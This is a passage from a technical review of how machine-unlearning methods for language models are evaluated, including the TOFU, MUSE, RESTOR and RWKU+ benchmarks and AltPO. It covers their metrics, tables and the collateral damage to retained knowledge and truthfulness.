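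Perplexity on fixed text avoids that problem but averages over every word. Suppose unlearning makes a model consistently choose "is" where the sentence needs "are", and the correct word's probability falls from 90 to 9 percent. If such a choice comes up once in 200 tokens and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 1 percent. Perplexity can also rise because the model predicts names and dates less well, even if its grammar is unchanged.

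The averages can still point to broad damage. *Multilingual Amnesia* reports perplexity on 500 web sentences in each of ten languages. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by an average of 0.55 across the languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44. In four of the ten runs, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning. These results show that the damage reached ordinary text, but they don't show which words or constructions became harder to predict.

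Fluency ratings come closer to what a reader would notice. *Decouple to Forget* has GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5 and rate relevance separately. This is useful because a reply can be fluent but irrelevant, such as "17 March" in answer to a question about a place. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* uses a classifier trained to recognise gibberish, but applies it to the forget set. *BLADE* (2026) shows its own method answering a forget-set question about *The Hunger Games* with tokens that form no language. A model that produces gibberish on the forget set may still write normally elsewhere, so ordinary prompts need a separate test.

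General benchmarks are also inconclusive. When Zare Zade and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term to make a model forget real people, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 64 to 59 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell from 76 to 27 percent. The larger drop could reflect trouble reading or writing longer passages, but GSM8K also tests arithmetic and reasoning. The pattern was also reversed with NPO, which lowered MMLU more than GSM8K.

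### The missing grammar test

Linguists use a more direct method based on minimal pairs. These are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, with only one sentence acceptable, such as "The friends of the cellist live in Oslo" and "The friends of the cellist lives in Oslo". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the example of "is" and "are", perplexity barely changed, but the score on the relevant pairs could fall from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero.

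*BLiMP* (2019) provides 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. Its sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for their limited structural variety and often implausible meanings. The pairs would still be useful for comparing a model before and after unlearning, but no published study appears to have done this with BLiMP or any similar set. The claim that unlearning degrades parsing (working out how the words in a sentence fit together) is therefore an inference from lost answers, token contributions and fluency scores.

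A direct test would need some minimal pairs that share the forget set's sentence forms and some that don't, along with questions whose answers are in the prompt. Given "The postman whom the baker knows lives in Ghent", a model that can still read the sentence should be able to answer who lives in Ghent, whatever facts it has lost. If it failed only on questions worded like those in the forget set, but still chose the correct sentence in minimal pairs, the damage would be to its ability to answer that type of question and not to its grammar as a whole.

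## Experiments with invented facts and a retrained reference model

The tests on facts about real people had no retrained reference model, so they could only compare a model with its own earlier state. When researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts, they know exactly what it learned and can train a reference model without those facts. Comparing the unlearned model with the reference shows whether unlearning removed too much. If the reference gets 30 percent of the questions about the target right by chance, an unlearned model that gets none right has lost something besides the target.

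### Two hundred authors who never existed

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run with a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "tides". Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

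Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's word overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The score starts well above zero because an answer can share words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the total). The reference model trains only on the other authors.

To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues compare a reworded version of each true answer with five false ones, such as romance instead of historical fiction as an author's genre. The truth ratio is

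R = (average probability of the false answers) / (probability of the reworded true answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the false answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the true one has 0.4, R is 0.25. A model that has never read about the author should usually give values closer to 1.

They calculate R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose 60 percent of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, but only 45 percent of the reference's are. If no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the test statistic D is 0.15. **Forget quality** is the p-value of this test, meaning the probability of a gap at least this wide if both sets of values came from the same distribution. For a forget set of N questions, their formula works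 out to approximately

p = 2 exp(−N D²).

A gap of 0.15 gives a forget quality of about 0.0002 on the 400 questions about 20 authors, which is a clear failure, but 0.81 on the 40 questions about two authors. Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes, and a high value on the smallest set may only mean that 40 questions were too few to reveal a difference.

A model can also fail the test without knowing any of the invented facts. When Maini and colleagues tested the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the fictional authors, its forget quality against the 10 percent reference was only 0.003. Unlike the original model, the reference had learned what such biographies look like from those of the other 180 authors. So a low score shows that a model differs from the reference, but not whether it has forgotten too little or too much.

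### Does forgetting invented authors damage knowledge of real ones?

Maini and colleagues measured collateral damage with questions on three subjects: the invented authors the model should still know, real authors, and general facts. They scored each set by word overlap, the probability of the correct answer and a version of the truth ratio. **Model utility** is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single bad score lowers it a lot. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give a utility of about 0.48, while their ordinary average is 0.81. The separate scores matter more here because the combined figure doesn't show which kind of knowledge the model lost.

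Maini and colleagues plotted those scores over the course of training. The clearest case is gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten invented authors, its word-overlap score fell sharply both on them and on the invented authors it was meant to retain. Its answers about real authors also got worse, though that score stayed higher, and the score on world facts hardly changed.

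Distance from the target may not be the only reason damage declines across the three sets, because the model did not learn them all at the same stage. It learned the retained invented authors during the recent fine-tuning, and the real authors and world facts in its main training. If fine-tuned facts are more fragile, the retained invented authors would be damaged most whatever their subject. The difference between real authors and world facts is better evidence for an effect of distance, because both come from the main training.

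In other runs, scores on all the sets fell to very low levels together. Some models produced gibberish on every set after only two passes through the forget set, even with a retain term. One wrote of an invented author's future, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

None of the four methods worked well. Besides gradient ascent and gradient difference, Maini and colleagues tested refusal tuning and a version of gradient ascent that kept predictions on the retain set close to their original values. With two authors to forget, utility looked stable for Llama-2-7B, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. With ten or twenty authors, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable.

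Larger forget sets also meant more updates. Each run went through the forget set five times in batches of 32 questions, so there were about 6 updates for two authors, 31 for ten and 62 for twenty. The drop in utility may therefore be due as much to the number of updates as to the amount of knowledge to remove.

Later work showed that such heavy losses depended on the method. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that gradient difference significantly reduced the utility of both of Maini and colleagues' models, but largely avoided this loss by replacing the gradient ascent term with a different loss function. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. For ten and twenty authors, its method came closest to the reference model's word overlap on the forgotten questions. Older methods scored far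 below the reference, and their answers were mostly nonsense. A test that checked only for correct answers would have counted those low scores as successful forgetting.

### News articles and novels

TOFU contains only short questions and answers. For MUSE, Shi and colleagues trained models on longer, real texts. One experiment used BBC articles published after the release of Llama-2-7B, with 0.8 million tokens of articles to forget and 1.6 million to keep. The other used a different model, whose main training had not included the Harry Potter books. The researchers trained it on the novels and on articles from a fan encyclopedia, then tried to make it forget the novels but keep the encyclopedia.

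"MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models" uses six criteria. Someone who asks for deletion may want the model to stop reciting the text, stop answering questions about it, and show no sign that the text was in its training data. A developer needs the model to keep its other knowledge and to handle large forget sets and repeated deletion requests.

To test for signs of past training, Shi and colleagues compared the forgotten texts with similar texts that the model had never seen. Take one text of each kind at random. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model finds the forgotten text more surprising, based on its least likely tokens. An AUC near 0.5 means that the two kinds look alike. The **privacy-leakage score** compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of the retrained reference:

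PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference.

The reference model had an AUC of 0.47 on the news articles. If the unlearned model predicts the forgotten text less well than the other text in 94 percent of pairs, the score is (0.94 − 0.47)/0.47, or +100 percent. The positive sign indicates over-scrubbing, since even a model never trained on the articles would predict them better. An AUC of 0.05 gives a score of about −89 percent, which indicates under-forgetting because the model still predicts the articles as if it had been trained on them. Shi and colleagues accept scores between −5 and +5 percent.

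The table shows their results for the two gradient methods, with two kinds of retain term. One is ordinary training on the retain set, and the other keeps the model's predictions on that set close to its original predictions. The target and retained columns give word overlap with correct answers, out of 100.

| Model | News: target | News: retained | News: PrivLeak | Books: target | Books: retained | Books: PrivLeak |
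|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5% |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | +5.2% | 0 | 0 | −25.0% |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary training | 31.0 | 27.3 | +108.1% | 0 | 10.7 | −26.5% |
| Gradient ascent, original predictions | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2% |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | +24.4% | 0 | 0 | −24.3% |
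| NPO, ordinary training | 54.6 | 40.5 | +105.8% | 0 | 22.8 | −30.8% |
| NPO, original predictions | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5% |

The reference models score about 30 on the target questions, so the correct result after unlearning is also about 30, not zero. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term pushed scores far below that level and left the models unable to answer anything. On the books, NPO with the original-predictions term came close to the reference on the target questions but scored 40 percent lower than the reference on the retained questions. Those questions are about the same fictional world, so forgetting the novels also damaged the encyclopedia knowledge that was supposed to survive. Eldan and Russinovich had acknowledged a similar loss in their released model.

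The sign of the privacy-leakage score is useful only while the model still works, so the score has to be read together with the retained knowledge. Plain gradient ascent scored +5.2 percent on the news articles, almost within the accepted range, although the model had lost all its measured knowledge. A collapsed model can assign about the same probability to every text, so its AUC ends up near 0.5. On the books, the same method scored negative, which would normally mean that too little had been unlearned.

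Shi and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which the retained score was below the reference model's. In the experiments on books, the original model already scored below the reference before unlearning began, so most of these runs probably ended after one pass. If so, one pass of gradient ascent through the novels was enough to destroy the model's answers.

To test repeated deletion requests, Shi and colleagues enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens, divided it into four parts and unlearned them one after another. Knowledge of the retained articles tended to fall significantly with each request. Privacy law can force a developer to handle requests separately, for example if it allows 30 days for each and the second arrives 31 days after the first.

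### Scores since 2024

Maini and colleagues called their methods weak baselines and hoped that others would improve on them. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for making Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors. They tried up to 27 settings for each method. They also reworded the test questions, because the original benchmark reuses questions from training.

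Their forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge, and a higher value means less remains. Their privacy score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the unlearned model matches the reference in tests for signs of past training. Their utility score combines model utility with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, and the original model scores 1.

| Method | Forgetting | Difference from reference | Privacy | Utility |
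|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | – | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | +0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.47 | +0.16 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | +0.21 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Refusal, preference version | 0.56 | +0.25 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | +0.32 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Refusal, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | +0.66 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

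SimNPO is a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't compare the current model with the original one. RMU changes the model's internal activity on the forget set and keeps it steady on the retain set. AltPO trains the model to prefer alternative facts generated by the model itself.

SimNPO came closest to the reference on forgetting and lost no utility. Gradient difference went furthest beyond the reference, and Dorna and colleagues cite it as a case of over-unlearning. NPO kept almost all of its utility but still over-scrubbed in the narrow sense of forgetting the forget set too much. It suppressed facts about the forgotten authors below the level in a model never trained on them.

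These scores look much better than those from 2024, but the comparison isn't exact, since the newer experiment involved a smaller model and a search over more settings. The published utility score also doesn't separate knowledge of real authors from knowledge of world facts, so it can't show whether the damage to the former has disappeared.

The way Dorna and colleagues chose settings may also have encouraged over-scrubbing. They selected each method's best settings by combining forgetting with utility, so a model scored higher for further forgetting even after it had forgotten more than the retrained reference model. Gradient difference ranked first among the final models on those two scores alone, but last when they added the privacy score. Developers working on real models would seldom have the retrained reference needed to make that correction.

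Planted facts are also useful for testing the measures. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts about the 20 authors and 30 without them. Given one model of each kind, the truth ratio would rank the model trained on the facts higher 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for simple word overlap.

### Whether the truth comes back

So far, the ideal result has been a model that doesn't know the target. In *RESTOR*, the model should instead know more after unlearning than before. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on false facts about real people and then unlearned them. The original model serves as the reference because it wasn't trained on the false facts.

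In the experiment, Llama-3-8B initially answered 65.8 percent of questions about 50 people correctly. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one of these people, such as a wrong birthplace or employer. Some versions of the passages also contained true facts about unrelated things, up to five for each false one. Surprisingly, adding true facts made the corruption worse. Training on false facts alone lowered accuracy to 61.5 percent, but training on the passages with the highest proportion of true facts lowered it to 44.5 percent.

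Rezaei and colleagues then made the model unlearn the passages, using general web text as the retain set so that the model couldn't relearn the true facts from it. They compared gradient ascent and NPO with a method that pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from those of the corrupted model. This method is called KL, after a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the 50 people.

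| True facts per false fact | Corrupted model | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

When the passages contained unrelated facts, NPO restored most of the lost knowledge, recovering about 91 percent of the drop in the last row. With false facts alone, the drop was only 4.4 points, and NPO recovered a little over a third of it. Gradient ascent left the model worse than it was after the corruption. KL mostly failed to restore the true answers when the passages contained unrelated material.

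Gradient ascent and NPO both made the planted falsehoods less likely. NPO made the original answers likely again, while gradient ascent raised the probability of other plausible but wrong answers. The two methods would have scored about the same on a test that only checked whether the model still repeated the falsehoods.

Unrelated facts in the passages caused part of the damage. When Rezaei and colleagues applied unlearning to the most heavily corrupted model using only the passages without unrelated facts, accuracy rose from 44.7 to 58.7 percent for KL and from 38.0 to 48.2 percent for gradient ascent. Accuracy for NPO changed little. This is direct evidence that training against a text also penalises content unrelated to the target.

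None of the three methods repaired another kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with those of five famous people, so that details of many other people's lives appeared to belong to the five. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3 to 30.9 percent. After unlearning, it was 32.4 percent with gradient ascent, 31.2 with NPO and 28.4 with KL. NPO's earlier success therefore depended on the kind of false material the model was trained on. Rezaei and colleagues also chose the training settings using a separate group of questions with known true answers, which a developer repairing a corrupted model might not have.

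### Are planted facts too easy to remove?

The main objection to these experiments is that a short round of fine-tuning doesn't store facts the way months of training on much of the internet does. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation in order to control exactly what the model has read. *PULSE* (2025), which tests models that handle images as well as text, objects that both TOFU and MUSE cover only fine-tuned knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that planted facts often remain relatively isolated from a model's other knowledge, so an unlearning method may only have to reverse the recent fine-tuning.

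The RESTOR results fit this explanation. The true facts could return without further training on them, so the false facts had probably covered up the true ones without erasing them. The experiment also made reversal easier than it would be in practice, because the corruption and the unlearning both changed the same small set of added weights. Rezaei and colleagues chose this setup to test whether a method could return the model to its original state.

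Ma and colleagues tested the objection more directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on invented entities and comparing these with celebrities it had learned about earlier. They used five unlearning methods and the same number of questions for each entity. Fine-tuned knowledge was more vulnerable, which supports the objection, but some of the difference may come from how often the facts were repeated and not from the stage of training. Celebrities appear very often in the main training data, and Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to remove even when a model learns all its facts in the same way.

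The best method may also depend on where the knowledge came from. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that techniques designed to correct individual facts in a model also did well at unlearning, particularly on facts from the main training. A ranking based on facts planted by fine-tuning could therefore undervalue them. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its method changes the model's internal activity on the forget set to resemble the activity produced by questions the model would decline. The paper reports success with both kinds of knowledge, although the choice of questions mattered more for fine-tuned facts.

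The objection means that TOFU could either underestimate or overestimate over-scrubbing. If real facts are harder to remove, developers will have to train harder against them, and TOFU will underestimate the damage to other knowledge. But TOFU's retain set also consists of fine-tuned facts. If those are unusually fragile, the sharp losses on that set overestimate the damage to well-established facts about real people. Separating these effects requires applying the same unlearning settings to planted and naturally learned facts of similar subject and frequency. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* partly does this by pairing real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, but it tracks performance on the forget set, not damage to neighbouring knowledge.

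## Experiments on hallucination outside the forgotten subject

TOFU and MUSE test whether a model retains the knowledge it should. A lower score on either can mean that the model has stopped answering or now answers falsely, a difference that would matter to users. The risk of false answers is greatest with counterfactual tuning, which trains a model to make false statements about a real person. Ye and colleagues tested whether such training also makes a model less truthful on unrelated subjects.

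### Retain cost and hallucination cost

Ye and colleagues added new measurements to RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, and called the result RWKU+. They applied seven unlearning methods to two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three of the methods teach substitute facts. Plain counterfactual tuning fine-tunes the model on invented passages about the person. A preference version trains the model to favour an invented passage over its own original description. AltPO gives the model several substitute answers to each question.

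The first measure is the retain cost, the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set. Before unlearning, the Llama model scored 0.923 on the forget set and 0.921 on the retain set. Plain counterfactual tuning reduced these scores to 0.624 and 0.532, a retain cost of 0.389/0.299, or 1.30. A value above 1 means that the model lost more accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep than on the material it was supposed to forget. Gradient ascent lost 0.128 on the retain set and 0.455 on the forget set, a retain cost of 0.28.

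Ye and colleagues describe the retain set as unrelated knowledge, but it consists of RWKU's questions about neighbouring facts, such as who starred in a film of the target's novel. Retain cost therefore measures damage close to the target. For damage further away, they used HaluEval, a collection of general queries with ChatGPT replies that people have labelled as hallucinated or not. From it they calculated a non-hallucination rate, which is higher for a more truthful model, and defined

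hallucination cost = (fall in the non-hallucination rate) / (accuracy lost on the forget set).

AltPO reduced the Llama model's non-hallucination rate from 0.708 to 0.454 and its forget score from 0.923 to 0.281. The ratio of the first drop to the second is 0.254/0.642, or about 0.40. A negative ratio would mean that the model became more truthful by this measure.

| Method | Llama: retain cost | Llama: non-hallucination rate | Mistral: retain cost | Mistral: non-hallucination rate |
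|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.708 | – | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.657 | 0.45 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.662 | 0.51 | 0.795 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.44 | 0.851 | 0.50 | 0.764 |
| Refusal, preference version | 0.54 | 0.918 | 0.58 | 0.715 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 1.30 | 0.382 | 1.60 | 0.706 |
| Counterfactual, preference version | 0.92 | 0.449 | 0.91 | 0.335 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.454 | 0.71 | 0.566 |

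The three methods that teach substitute facts had the highest retain and hallucination costs on Llama and on Mistral, where their hallucination costs ranged from 0.49 for AltPO to 0.97 for the preference version. Gradient ascent and NPO had hallucination costs of about 0.1 or less.

The ratio of retain score lost to target knowledge removed can be high because a method does heavy damage or because it forgets little. Plain counterfactual tuning and AltPO lowered the Llama model's retain score by almost the same amount, 0.389 and 0.393. AltPO's ratio is less than half as high because it removed more than twice as much of the target.

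Some of the published ratios are also wrong. For plain counterfactual tuning on Llama, the paper reports a hallucination cost of 1.235, but dividing its scores (0.326/0.299) gives 1.09. For the preference version, it reports 0.499, but the scores give 0.47. These errors don't change the ranking.

### Does the model invent more, or know less?

Ye and colleagues conclude that training a model to fit false targets leaves it with a "persistent fabrication bias". They compare this bias with the over-refusal that refusal tuning causes.

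Refusals also complicate the measurement. The Llama model's non-hallucination rate rose from 0.708 to 0.851 after refusal tuning, and to 0.918 after the preference version. Neither method taught the model new facts. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models scored well because they refused more often, which may score well under HaluEval's criteria. The same two methods reduced Mistral's rate by 0.055 and 0.104. The second drop is almost as large as the 0.113 drop from plain counterfactual tuning, so the Mistral results do not support a simple division between truthful refusals and untruthful substitutes.

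The paper doesn't explain how Ye and colleagues scored HaluEval. Researchers can let a model answer the queries and grade its replies, or show it a finished reply and ask whether the reply contains a hallucination. If Ye and colleagues used the second method, the lower rate means that the model became worse at recognising hallucinations, not that it produced more of them.

Lost knowledge could also explain part of the fall. The paper defines hallucination spillover as a rise in the probability that the model's answer to an unrelated question differs from the correct one. A model would meet this definition if it had forgotten the answer and guessed, or if it said "I don't know". Jin and colleagues had already found that counterfactual tuning halved a model's score on the TriviaQA quiz, so it does destroy some general knowledge.

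In Mistral, gradient ascent and plain counterfactual tuning damaged neighbouring knowledge almost equally, reducing the retain score by 0.241 and 0.235. But the non-hallucination rate fell by 0.047 after gradient ascent and by 0.113 after counterfactual tuning. If lost knowledge fully explained the hallucination, the two falls should have been similar. The difference supports the idea that training on falsehoods does some additional harm, although the evidence comes from one pair of runs with a single random seed.

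A better control would be to fine-tune the same model on an equal number of true passages about the same people and then repeat the HaluEval test. If the rate still fell, the cause would be the amount of training rather than the false content. The graders would also need to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

### When the substitute facts contradict each other

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the heavy damage to knowledge the model should retain to the way developers write the invented material. Many pipelines generate each false passage separately with a language model, so one passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. The researchers call this **knowledge conflict**. The conflict is explicit if two passages give different values for the same fact, and implicit if only their consequences clash, as when separate changes to King's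 father and grandfather produce an impossible family tree.

A small example shows why this could be harmful. Suppose that "Beijing" and "Tokyo" are the only possible next tokens after "Stephen King was born in" and that each has a probability of 50 percent. A passage with "Beijing" raises the logit of "Beijing" and lowers the logit of "Tokyo", each by half a step. A passage with "Tokyo" does the opposite. The average loss over the two passages cannot fall any further, but each passage still changes the logits by half a step. If every passage said "Beijing", the changes would shrink as the model learned the answer.

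To look for this effect, Ye and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on each passage and compared the gradients in pairs using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. The two birthplaces above have a similarity of −1 at the logits. Whole passages usually have a higher similarity because they also share ordinary words.

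Fewer than 10 percent of the pairs of true passages had a negative gradient similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of invented passages. Two features of the test may exaggerate this contrast. A new set of LoRA weights gives similarities near zero, so Ye and colleagues first trained the model for 100 steps on other invented passages. The true passages may have had similar gradients partly because they all counteracted that training. Passages with similar wording also tend to have similar gradients, whether or not their facts agree.

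The researchers then built a set of invented passages without contradictions:

1. They extracted a person's birth date, birthplace, education, family relationships and similar attributes from a biography.
2. A language model replaced these with false values that had to fit together, so that a birthplace of Beijing required China as the country.
3. A language model wrote 500 passages from the false profile. A program searched each one for deviations from the profile, and the pipeline discarded and rewrote any passage that failed.

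The average similarity in the new set was 0.694, and almost no pairs had a negative similarity. Ye and colleagues mixed these passages with the original ones in different proportions and trained the Llama model on each mixture. The last column below gives the drop in retain performance, calculated from the untouched model's scores of 0.923 and 0.921.

| Share of conflict-free passages | Forget score | Retain score | TriviaQA | Retain cost |
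|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

Removing all the conflicting passages reduced the forget score from 0.488 to 0.376, so the model forgot more. Its retain score barely changed, from 0.572 to 0.566. Ye and colleagues describe this as stronger suppression "without collateral damage to unrelated knowledge". But the original model scored 0.921 on the retain questions, so unlearning removed more than a third of that score with or without the conflicting passages.

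The score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 0.475 to 0.441. Jin and colleagues had measured about 0.535 for the untouched model. The score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, stayed almost the same, at 0.510 and 0.513. Ye and colleagues did not run HaluEval on the conflict-free model, so nobody knows whether consistent falsehoods spread less to other subjects. A model trained on consistent falsehoods might even mislead users more effectively about the target, because its false biography would not contradict itself.

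Ye and colleagues also conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result, because the forget score improved only when they removed the last 10 percent. With 90 percent removed, the retain cost had already fallen from 0.80 to 0.69, most of its total decline, and the model kept more neighbouring knowledge than it did with all of them removed.

The starting point of this experiment also doesn't match the main comparison. With no conflict-free passages, the method should be the same plain counterfactual tuning, but the forget and retain scores are 0.488 and 0.572 here and 0.624 and 0.532 in the main comparison. The retain cost is 0.80 here and 1.30 there. The paper doesn't mention the difference. It lists the learning rate, number of passes and batch size for the mixing experiment but not for the main one, so different settings are a likely cause. The two experiments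 may also have used different sets of invented passages.

Whatever the cause, the gap of 0.50 between two versions of the same method is more than three times the 0.15 reduction in harm from removing every conflict. The harm from counterfactual tuning therefore varies, and the figure of 1.30 describes only one run. Even the lowest harm in the mixing experiment, 0.65, is about twice that of gradient ascent or NPO in the main comparison.

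### The argument for substitute answers

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) introduce AltPO and argue for training a model on false answers despite these costs. They argue that gradient ascent and NPO only train a model against saying certain things about the target, so it often produces nonsense. Refusal tuning does give the model a reply, but it uses the same few refusals for every question, and these look so different from the model's usual answers that the weights have to change more to produce them. A plausible answer to the same question is closer to what the model would write anyway.

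AltPO first gives the model each question in the forget set with its true answer and asks for a substitute answer with changed facts. The developer can instead use a different model that never saw the target, which reduces the risk that a substitute reveals the truth. In one test, substitutes from such a model worked about as well.

The training objective extends NPO. Let r be the probability of the true answer divided by its probability before unlearning, and let s be the same ratio for the substitute. With β again a positive constant, the NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β). The AltPO loss can be written as

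(2/β) log(1 + (r/s)^β).

If training damages the model so badly that both the true answer and the substitute become a hundred times less likely, r falls from 1 to 0.01 under NPO and the loss shrinks, as if the training had succeeded. Under AltPO, r/s stays at 1, so the damage doesn't reduce the loss. AltPO's loss falls only when the true answer becomes less likely relative to the substitute. AltPO also adds ordinary training on the retain set.

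Mekala and colleagues tested this on the TOFU benchmark, with 20 fictional authors to forget. Besides using the benchmark's own scores, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply about a forgotten author made sense and agreed with the question. A made-up answer could pass this check, since a model that had never read about the author might also make up an answer.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible replies about forgotten authors |
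|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Refusal, preference version | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO looked successful on the first two scores, but most of its replies about the forgotten authors were nonsensical or contradicted the question. How badly it failed is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives NPO 0.52 instead of 0.20. AltPO's remaining errors came from replies that slightly altered people's names.

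When Mekala and colleagues trained only on substitute answers, without the part of the objective that makes the true answer less likely, forget quality dropped to almost zero. A model can learn a false answer without losing the true one. This may be why plain counterfactual tuning, which also lacks that part, caused so little forgetting in Ye and colleagues' main comparison.

AltPO deliberately trains a model on conflicting answers, normally five different substitutes for each question, because a single substitute would leave the model confidently repeating one particular falsehood. The Wattenbach experiment averaged over replacement names for a similar reason. As the number of substitutes rose from one to ten, the average probability the model assigned to its own replies about forgotten authors fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a filter could then block low-confidence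 answers. Such a filter would need a carefully chosen threshold, because the average was 0.78 with the default five substitutes, compared with 0.89 for the retrained reference model.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, AltPO had a retain cost of 0.61 despite its contradictory answers, slightly below the 0.65 of the conflict-free passages. This weakens the case that contradictions cause all the damage. The two methods differ in other ways, so contradictions may still do harm, but consistency was clearly not necessary for a retain cost this low.

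AltPO preserved all of the model's utility in Mekala and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, but it cut the non-hallucination rate by 0.254 in Ye and colleagues' test on the Llama model. Mekala and colleagues targeted invented authors and trained on the retain set throughout. Ye and colleagues targeted famous people, and they don't mention retain-set training in their description of AltPO. TOFU's utility score also doesn't count fabricated answers, so it could miss some of what HaluEval detects.

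Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should admit ignorance about the target or behave like a retrained model, which may hallucinate. If it should behave like a retrained model, some invented answers about a forgotten author are acceptable, but new false answers about other subjects are not.

### Unlearning false answers instead of true ones

Other researchers have used unlearning to make models hallucinate less, by putting false answers in the forget set and training the model not to give them. *Large Language Model Unlearning* tried this in 2023 with wrong answers from HaluEval, which Ye and colleagues later used to measure the harm. It applied gradient ascent to these answers while keeping the model's predictions on TruthfulQA questions close to those of the original model.

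The evaluation compared each reply with the correct answer and with HaluEval's false one, and counted it as hallucinated if it was at least 10 percent more similar to the false answer. On misleading questions that had not appeared in training, the hallucination rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 45.5 to 8.5 percent. But the share of distinct tokens in a reply also fell, from 0.473 to 0.012. The paper gives no fluency score for these replies because more than 80 percent of the text consisted of one repeated character. Such a reply is no closer to the false answer than to the correct one, so the evaluation doesn't count it as hallucinated.

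The 2023 paper's stated aim was to stop wrong answers, not to produce correct ones. It argues that nonsense is better than misinformation when a developer has only bad examples to train on. It suggests that the model learned to recognise misleading questions as a type and to give them no useful reply. This drastic form of refusal is another example of how a hallucination rate can improve without any gain in knowledge.

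*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) avoids this outcome by working on a kind of falsehood that a program can check. Programmers often rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's recommendation.

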